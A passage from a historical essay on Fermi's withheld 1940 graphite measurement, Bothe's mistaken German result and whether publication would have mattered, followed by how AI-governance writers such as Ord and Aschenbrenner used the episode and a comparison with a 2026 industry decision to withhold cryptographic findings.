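Publication would have mattered more in January 1941, when Bothe and Jensen obtained 7.5 ± 1 mb. They found no conflict with earlier work because the best published measurement, from Copenhagen in 1937, had set only an upper limit of 10 mb. They could discount Heisenberg's 3 mb because it was only an estimate. Fermi's 3.0 mb was a measurement, and it was below their result by four and a half times their stated uncertainty. It would have been harder to dismiss, especially since Fermi had invented the cadmium technique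 they were using.

Bothe might still have trusted his own experiment, which was careful and seemed to rule out impurities. He would even have been right to suspect an error in Fermi's. But the best evidence that Fermi's result could have changed minds in Germany comes from Britain. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped from France to Cambridge, also overestimated carbon's absorption, and a comparison with Fermi's result eventually exposed the mistake. Rhodes contrasts them with Bothe, who had no such check.

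Fermi had used several tons of ordinary commercial graphite and believed that its absorption cross section was only 3 mb. The paper might therefore also have led German readers to conclude that industry could already make graphite nearly as good as pure carbon. That conclusion was false, but it would have been useful to Germany, because the Army later rejected graphite on the grounds that nobody could make it purer. No document shows that anyone would have drawn this conclusion, but it seems that it would more likely have changed the project than the value for carbon alone.

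The same value as Fermi's appeared in a German journal in 1942, when Kurt Diebner and two colleagues published a table of neutron data that gave carbon's absorption as 3 mb and credited the figure to Bothe. Diebner later told Bothe that it was probably a typographical error, while Park and colleagues think Diebner had reproduced Heisenberg's old estimate. The Germans did not return to graphite after the table appeared. This is weak evidence of how an American paper would have affected them, however, because Bothe knew the figure was not his and the Army had made its decision early that year.

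### The correction Germany already had

Fermi's paper might have shown the German Army that Bothe's figure for carbon was too high, but the Army learned much the same thing from Hanle. By April 1941 he had shown that boron could explain the high figure, and the Army took this into account ten months later.

Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known of Hanle's results and combined them with the scattering value he used in 1944, he could have obtained about 5.0 mb for pure carbon, almost the same as the 4.9 mb that the Manhattan Project adopted. The exact result would have depended on which boron cross section he chose. German measurements ranged from 390 to 545 barns, which would have given him between about 4 and 5 mb for pure carbon, well below Höcker's limit of 7.8 mb.

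German scientists had all the information they needed to correct the error in Bothe's graphite measurement, but it was divided among separate laboratories, and the Army decided who saw which report. The Army's secrecy may have done as much as Fermi's to keep Bothe from finding his mistake.

Fermi's paper could still have saved time. Hanle's first result was rough, and he did not report a narrower range until 17 March 1942, more than two weeks after the date of the Army's review. By then he doubted that further work was worthwhile unless the project was still considering carbon. If Bothe had had an American measurement, he might have begun looking for boron as soon as he saw his own result. The search could then have started up to three months earlier, led by one of the project's best experimenters.

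### Whether Germany could have made purer graphite

Even if the German scientists had known about the boron in their graphite, they would still have had to remove it. By the corrected figures, the Siemens graphite had an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns (mb). The American grade that brought a pile close to a chain reaction measured 4.5 mb, and the grade that achieved one measured 4.1 mb. Germany would have had to cut absorption by more than 40% to match either grade.

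Park and colleagues think Germany could not have obtained graphite pure enough for a reactor. Imports of American petroleum coke had stopped before Fermi made his measurement, and the chlorine treatment that removes boron dates from 1947. Coke of any kind was scarce because the steel and aluminium industries depended on it, and Hitler told his advisers that the war was lost if the shortage kept steel output from rising as planned. A former student of Bothe's showed in 1980 that a pile built from the existing graphite would have had to be impractically larger than the Chicago reactor.

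Carbon made from sugar was one other possibility. Joos had found that it contained almost no boron, and Bothe suggested in June 1940 that a manufacturer might turn it into dense blocks with the process used for electrographite. Sugar is about 42% carbon by weight, so matching the 385 tons of graphite in the Chicago reactor would have taken at least 900 tons of sugar, a conceivable amount for a country that grew its own sugar beet. But Joos's sugar carbon was a foam that he had compressed to only 1.0 gram per cubic centimetre, compared with 1.68 for the Siemens blocks, and a less dense moderator needs a larger pile. Nobody had shown that the process would work on a scale of tons, and some sugar contained boron.

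The American experience gives some reason to doubt that the problem was insoluble. National Carbon had also balked at the research needed, until the government gave the work overriding priority. A trusted American result in the summer of 1940 might have led German officials to put the same pressure on Siemens Plania. But the Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually clean coke, which Germany could not have obtained by putting pressure on a manufacturer.

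### Whether the Army would have paid for it

By the time the German Army reviewed the project, the war had turned against Germany. In December 1941 the Soviet army drove German forces back near Moscow and the United States entered the war. Army Ordnance then said it could justify the uranium work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. Park and colleagues take this from Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024). After the review the Army handed the project to the Ministry of Education.

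The American timetable makes it doubtful that graphite would have looked promising enough by then to change this decision. Fermi's group took two years and eight months to get from its first measurement to a working reactor. If Germany had started in July 1940 and moved just as fast, it would have had a reactor in March 1943. In February 1942 even the Americans could not have promised the German Army a certain application, because their best reported pile was still well short of a chain reaction and they had only just begun to secure cleaner graphite.

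They also had the resources to continue without that certainty. When Norman Hilberry offered National Carbon the highest wartime priority, an official told him that he had "stopped the entire graphite business", and the government took over the company's production within a week. Germany would have had to take similar measures with far less coke to spare. Building a first reactor would also have been only the start of the work. Ord estimates that the American programme used about 2,000 tonnes of graphite, and its plutonium plant accounted for a fifth of the $1.83 billion total cost.

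However, graphite would have freed the German project from its dependence on the Norwegian heavy-water plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. A successful test in 1941 might have persuaded the Army to wait a little longer, and German physicists might then have had an experimental reactor before the end of the war. That is possible, but it would have required both a source of pure carbon and a more patient Army. A German plutonium bomb before 1945 would have required much more and seems very unlikely.

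Szilard's withheld paper on a graphite reactor might also have helped the Germans. Weart thought that its calculations would have stimulated work in several countries. Szilard had realised in July 1939 that lumps of uranium should sit in a regular lattice inside the moderator. The Germans used layers in most of their experiments. According to Ord, they first tried a lattice in February 1945, when it brought them very close to a chain reaction in heavy water. If Szilard's paper had shown them the lattice in 1940, it might have helped them more than Fermi's value, because they could have used a lattice without purer graphite.

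### The effects on Britain and the Soviet Union

The secrecy also left an ally, Britain, mistaken about carbon. Halban and Kowarski had committed themselves to heavy water before they fled France, and Weart says that the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Publishing the result, or sending a private copy to Cambridge, could have corrected them sooner.

The delay probably did little harm during the war. British physicists were mainly pursuing a bomb made of uranium-235, which needs no reactor. By 1941 they had decided that such a bomb was too hard for Britain to build but might not be very hard for the United States. Wellerstein considers their report to the Americans, rather than Szilard and Einstein's letter, the turning point for the American programme.

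Ord writes that Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940. If so, German readers could have opened the journal where Fermi would have published and found much of what he was withholding. But Ord cites no source for this. The Soviet paper that JF Ptak Science Books describes from that year's *Physical Review* is by Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, who reported that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it. That paper doesn't support the claim about graphite, which so far rests only on Ord's statement.

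Weart's statement that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon can be reconciled with Ord's account. Around 1940 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that graphite could sustain a chain reaction if the uranium were slightly enriched in uranium-235. Ord explains that Soviet physicists set graphite aside because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which need enriched uranium. They thought of a lattice only in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. They would not have discovered this mistake from Fermi's value alone.

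American secrecy gave the Soviets a different clue. Flerov searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that Britain, the United States and Germany had published none for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin in 1942 that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb. Ord, following Rhodes, writes that Soviet physicists noticed in 1940 that names were missing from the journals. They may have been suspicious that early, but Breit's committee had only started work that June, and a two-year gap would have been much more convincing.

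It is hard to tell how much the clue mattered, because Soviet spies were reporting on the Allied work at the same time. The Soviet project remained small even in 1943, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The censorship was not much of a secret anyway. While Berkeley's largest cyclotron was still half built, TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving itself away like this. But the clue was the disappearance of a whole field, and Flerov would hardly have noticed one missing carbon measurement.

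## How writers on AI have used the episode, 2013 to 2026

Writers concerned about advanced AI took an interest in the bomb's early history because it was a rare case of scientists foreseeing a dangerous technology and trying to limit the danger. The graphite measurement is a small part of that history, but the part where secrecy seems to have worked. Much of what these writers say about it goes back to Rhodes, including the judgement that the secrecy came just in time.

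### Early uses, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, asked whether political and business leaders could handle human-level AI without special efforts by people worried about it. It sought historical comparisons for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and listed nuclear weapons first. A commenter later posted extracts from audiobooks that seemed relevant, including Rhodes's passage on Fermi and Bothe. The commenter was only collecting material and did not test Rhodes's claim.

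Grace's 72-page report for MIRI, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), tested the wider story about Szilard, whom people had cited as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report*, she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things could have gone. She added that this may have made little difference, because the German programme ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. These findings are compatible, since an action can reduce risk on average without changing what actually happens. The expected effect matters more to anyone deciding whether to withhold a result, because nobody in 1940 could know how badly the German project would go.

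MIRI's summary blurs the chronology. It describes the secrecy effort as largely ending when Joliot declined to hold back his paper in April 1939. The graphite decision, Turner's withheld paper on plutonium and Breit's committee all came a year later, and the summary does not mention graphite.

Some people had suggested that AI safety work belongs to a class of efforts that rarely succeed. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, investigated whether such efforts usually fail or whether people seldom attempt them. Its *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looks for cases with a new kind of danger, little concern among leading scientists, a complicated prediction, a remedy with few other uses, little feedback, and action at least fifteen years ahead. It treats Szilard's secrecy campaign as a reasonable match, partly because withholding papers has little use beyond slowing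 research abroad.

The graphite decision fits those criteria poorly. By the spring of 1940 Szilard was worried about a government already at war, and he was not planning fifteen years ahead. The campaign also had plenty of feedback, since its first attempt had failed only a year before.

Others have doubted that the scientists had much influence. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argued that Szilard and his colleagues failed to sway the main decisions about the bomb. Reviewing their report in *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) accepted that people who want influence must understand the institutions around them, but was not fully convinced that they must make the decisions themselves. The graphite episode supports this more modest view. Szilard could not persuade Fermi, but he had spent a year making secrecy a question that Pegram, whom Fermi listened to, had to consider.

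### Ord's lessons on secrecy and spying

In his 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord described the bomb's development as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. He listed some differences between the two cases: the world was no longer on the brink of total war, AI was not in itself a weapon, and companies might take the place of national programmes.

Ord thinks that Fermi's silence probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water, though he adds in a footnote that publication might not have helped the Germans. He also writes that they never worked out their mistake about graphite. That is wrong, since Hanle found the boron and the German Army's review mentioned it. But Ord makes a good point about why the mistake mattered so much. Graphite should not have been very hard to assess, but once a team had a wrong answer, it had little reason to try again.

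Ord considers the feasibility of atomic weapons one of the most important secrets. He compares the governments' position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government that doubted whether a bomb was possible risked spending a fortune for nothing, and knowing that a bomb would work removed much of that risk. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after its spies had reported on the Allied work, and again after Hiroshima. Fermi's value would have been a similar but weaker hint that a reactor made from cheap materials was worth pursuing.

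Ord also describes a case in which censorship drew attention to the information it was meant to hide. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The censors removed the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important.

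Ord draws his main advice about AI from the history of spying. By one Soviet estimate, agents passed on about 10,000 pages about the bomb, and Ord reckons that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He expects that an AI project with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, would leak ideas about as fast. A developer therefore could not count on building powerful AI first and then using its lead to make the system safe, and would have to do the safety research alongside the rest of the work.

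### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that American AI companies had such poor security that they were in effect handing their work to China. He wanted them to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and what he called algorithmic secrets, the discoveries that let a company train better models. He thought protecting the secrets was more urgent. He estimated that keeping them could be worth as much to the United States as having ten to a hundred times the computing power, whereas export controls on chips raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold.

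The graphite story comes near the end of his argument. He writes that Szilard's appeals succeeded at the last minute, that Bothe had no other measurement to check his own against, and that the resulting choice of heavy water was "a decisive wrong path" that doomed the German weapons effort. He cites Rhodes and repeats Rhodes's date of autumn 1940 for the measurement, which is several months too late, since Fermi had his value by mid-May.

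Aschenbrenner also calls graphite a moderator "for a bomb", but the bombs dropped on Japan had no moderator. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Szilard suggested graphite in July 1939 as a way to get a chain reaction in natural uranium, which means in a reactor. The reactor mattered for weapons because it could make plutonium, but neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of that before Turner's letter arrived at the end of May. So they had probably agreed to withhold the value before they knew the main reason it was dangerous. Their decision therefore looks more like general caution than precise foresight, which may make it a more useful example for researchers who cannot tell what their results will lead to.

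Fermi agreed to withhold the graphite measurement only when Pegram pressed him, after Szilard's appeals had failed. Germany's impure graphite, its shortage of clean coke and the German Army's impatience all make it doubtful that the graphite path was decisive.

Even an accurate account of the episode would give Aschenbrenner limited support. Fermi's value stayed secret because he did not publish it, and there is no sign that Germany tried to steal it. But Aschenbrenner says the leading AI companies had already stopped publishing their advances, so they were already doing what Fermi did. He wanted protection against spies, including strict staff vetting, isolated data centres and research in secure rooms, and he thought this would be possible only with government help. The Manhattan Project is a much closer precedent for that, and Soviet agents got through its security. He could fairly reply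 that this only shows how much more protection is needed, but that argument doesn't depend on the graphite measurement.

He also answers the objection that strict security would slow American research. He argues that a single company might refuse to accept a 10% slowdown while its competitors carried on, but that the country would be better off with 90% of its speed and a real lead than with full speed and everything stolen. He adds that the government will eventually demand tight security anyway, and that a sudden crackdown would be more disruptive. A lead of one or two years would also leave time for safety work that a lead of one or two months would not. But the 10% is only an illustration, and the argument depends heavily on it.

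### The costs of secrecy

The history of the bomb suggests that secrecy can do more harm than this. When British scientists reported in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his committee's scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. Briggs may have been slow as much as secretive, but the effect on the Americans was the same, a delay that Ord puts at five months.

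In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein quotes a letter that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, sent to President Truman in September 1945. Bush wrote that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from the Soviet Union without also keeping them from most American scientists. If both countries tried to work in secret, he argued, Soviet spies would learn a good deal from American science and the Americans would learn little in return. He thought that sharing the underlying science, but not the bomb's construction details, would do the United States little harm and might help prevent a secret arms race.

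Wellerstein also explains how control over the initially voluntary secrecy passed from individual physicists, who censored themselves, to the journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the Army. The people who built the early arrangements expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. If AI researchers agree among themselves to withhold results, a government could likewise later decide when they may publish.

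Some writers on AI draw a different lesson from the same history, that scientists should make sure a race is real before joining it. Many scientists worked on the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, yet the German Army gave up the uranium project in 1942, before the American effort reached full scale. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme. These writers consider secrecy dangerous because it hides the evidence that would end a race and helps officials sideline doubters.

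That is a stronger objection to the later bomb project than to Fermi's decision. Germany had an active uranium project in 1940, and its researchers were considering graphite. During the later bomb project, the German Army kept its uranium reports secret, so the Americans could not learn from them whether the German work was thriving or had stalled.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what spies took from the Manhattan Project, gives arguments for and against secrecy in AI. Spying can shrink the leading project's advantage and make rivals more hostile, which could leave everyone less willing to spend time on safety. People who care about safety might therefore oppose spying whichever company they prefer. But secrecy can make AI systems more opaque, and heavy-handed security could drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects.

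### Testing the analogy

Halban's group in France and later Britain and Bothe's group in Germany did graphite experiments similar to Fermi's, and both found too much absorption. If Fermi's silence helped, it was because other groups had made a mistake that they could not easily see. AI companies are usually in a different position, because a company that finds a better training method can see the improvement in its own models. The graphite case is closer to one in which a rival tries a good idea, gets poor results because of a hidden bug, and drops it. An announcement that the idea worked, even without details, could then lead the rival to try again.

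How much a rival must learn also matters. Fermi's value could fit in a telegram. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* identifies the comparable AI secrets as simple, abstract ideas, which spies can pass on most easily. Engineering detail takes thousands of pages, and a researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing is even harder to steal. The essay adds that stolen algorithms would matter less if today's methods need only more computing power to produce transformative AI. Similarly, knowing the right value for graphite would not have given Germany the clean coke it needed. Restrictions on information and materials can also support each other. The Western Allies bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviets used stolen plans for a plutonium bomb, which they could build with poorer ore.

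Secrecy gains less time when a discovery is obvious to others in the field. According to Ord, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another after the news of fission. The Americans worked out the plutonium route in May 1940, the Germans in July and the British early the next year, so keeping Turner's paper from Germany gained about two months. Germany took longer to correct its error about graphite, since Hanle first reported on the boron almost a year after Fermi had his value. The chain reaction and the plutonium route followed from what physicists already knew, but the graphite measurement was harder to repeat because it required care and undetected boron could spoil it.

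Silence also works best against a rival who depends on published papers. Szilard was mainly worried about Germany, whose spies seem to have achieved little. Soviet spies achieved more. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British bomb report in September 1941, around the time American scientists first saw it. Aschenbrenner worries about Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and withholding a paper would do little to stop them because they can all use spies or hackers.

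### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement announcing that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies did not compare their decision to the one in 1940, but it is similar in that researchers had a result that could help an adversary and held back the part that seemed most useful.

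The companies have less reason than Fermi had to expect that nobody else will find what they are withholding. They made their discoveries separately and within months of each other, so a third developer could plausibly do the same. They acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones, which recalls Joliot's objection that a pact could work only if it included every laboratory likely to study the question. To defend their own research, they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The same argument is a reason to doubt that withholding the methods can work for long.

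The potential adversary is also harder to identify. Only a government could have made much use of Fermi's value, while criminals as well as states might exploit a flaw in widely used cryptography. A spy who stole a capable enough model might also be able to rediscover the attack without ever seeing the method. The companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and their internal models from helping to develop new attacks. Columbia had no comparable problem because it did not sell a product that could repeat Fermi's measurement.

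Unlike Fermi, the companies revealed that they had found something. This gave attackers the kind of hint that Ord considers so valuable, but it also warned people who could protect themselves. Newer standards without these weaknesses already exist, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Every system that switches makes the secret less dangerous, so even a short delay could be useful. Fermi's silence had no such purpose, because nobody could have used the time to make a German reactor harmless.

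Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to the paper, neither attack affected systems in use at the time, which probably explains why Anthropic published them but held back in December. Whether an attack affects systems in use is a clearer test than any the physicists had in 1940. However, the joint statement gives no date for releasing the withheld methods, whereas Breit at least told his authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually.
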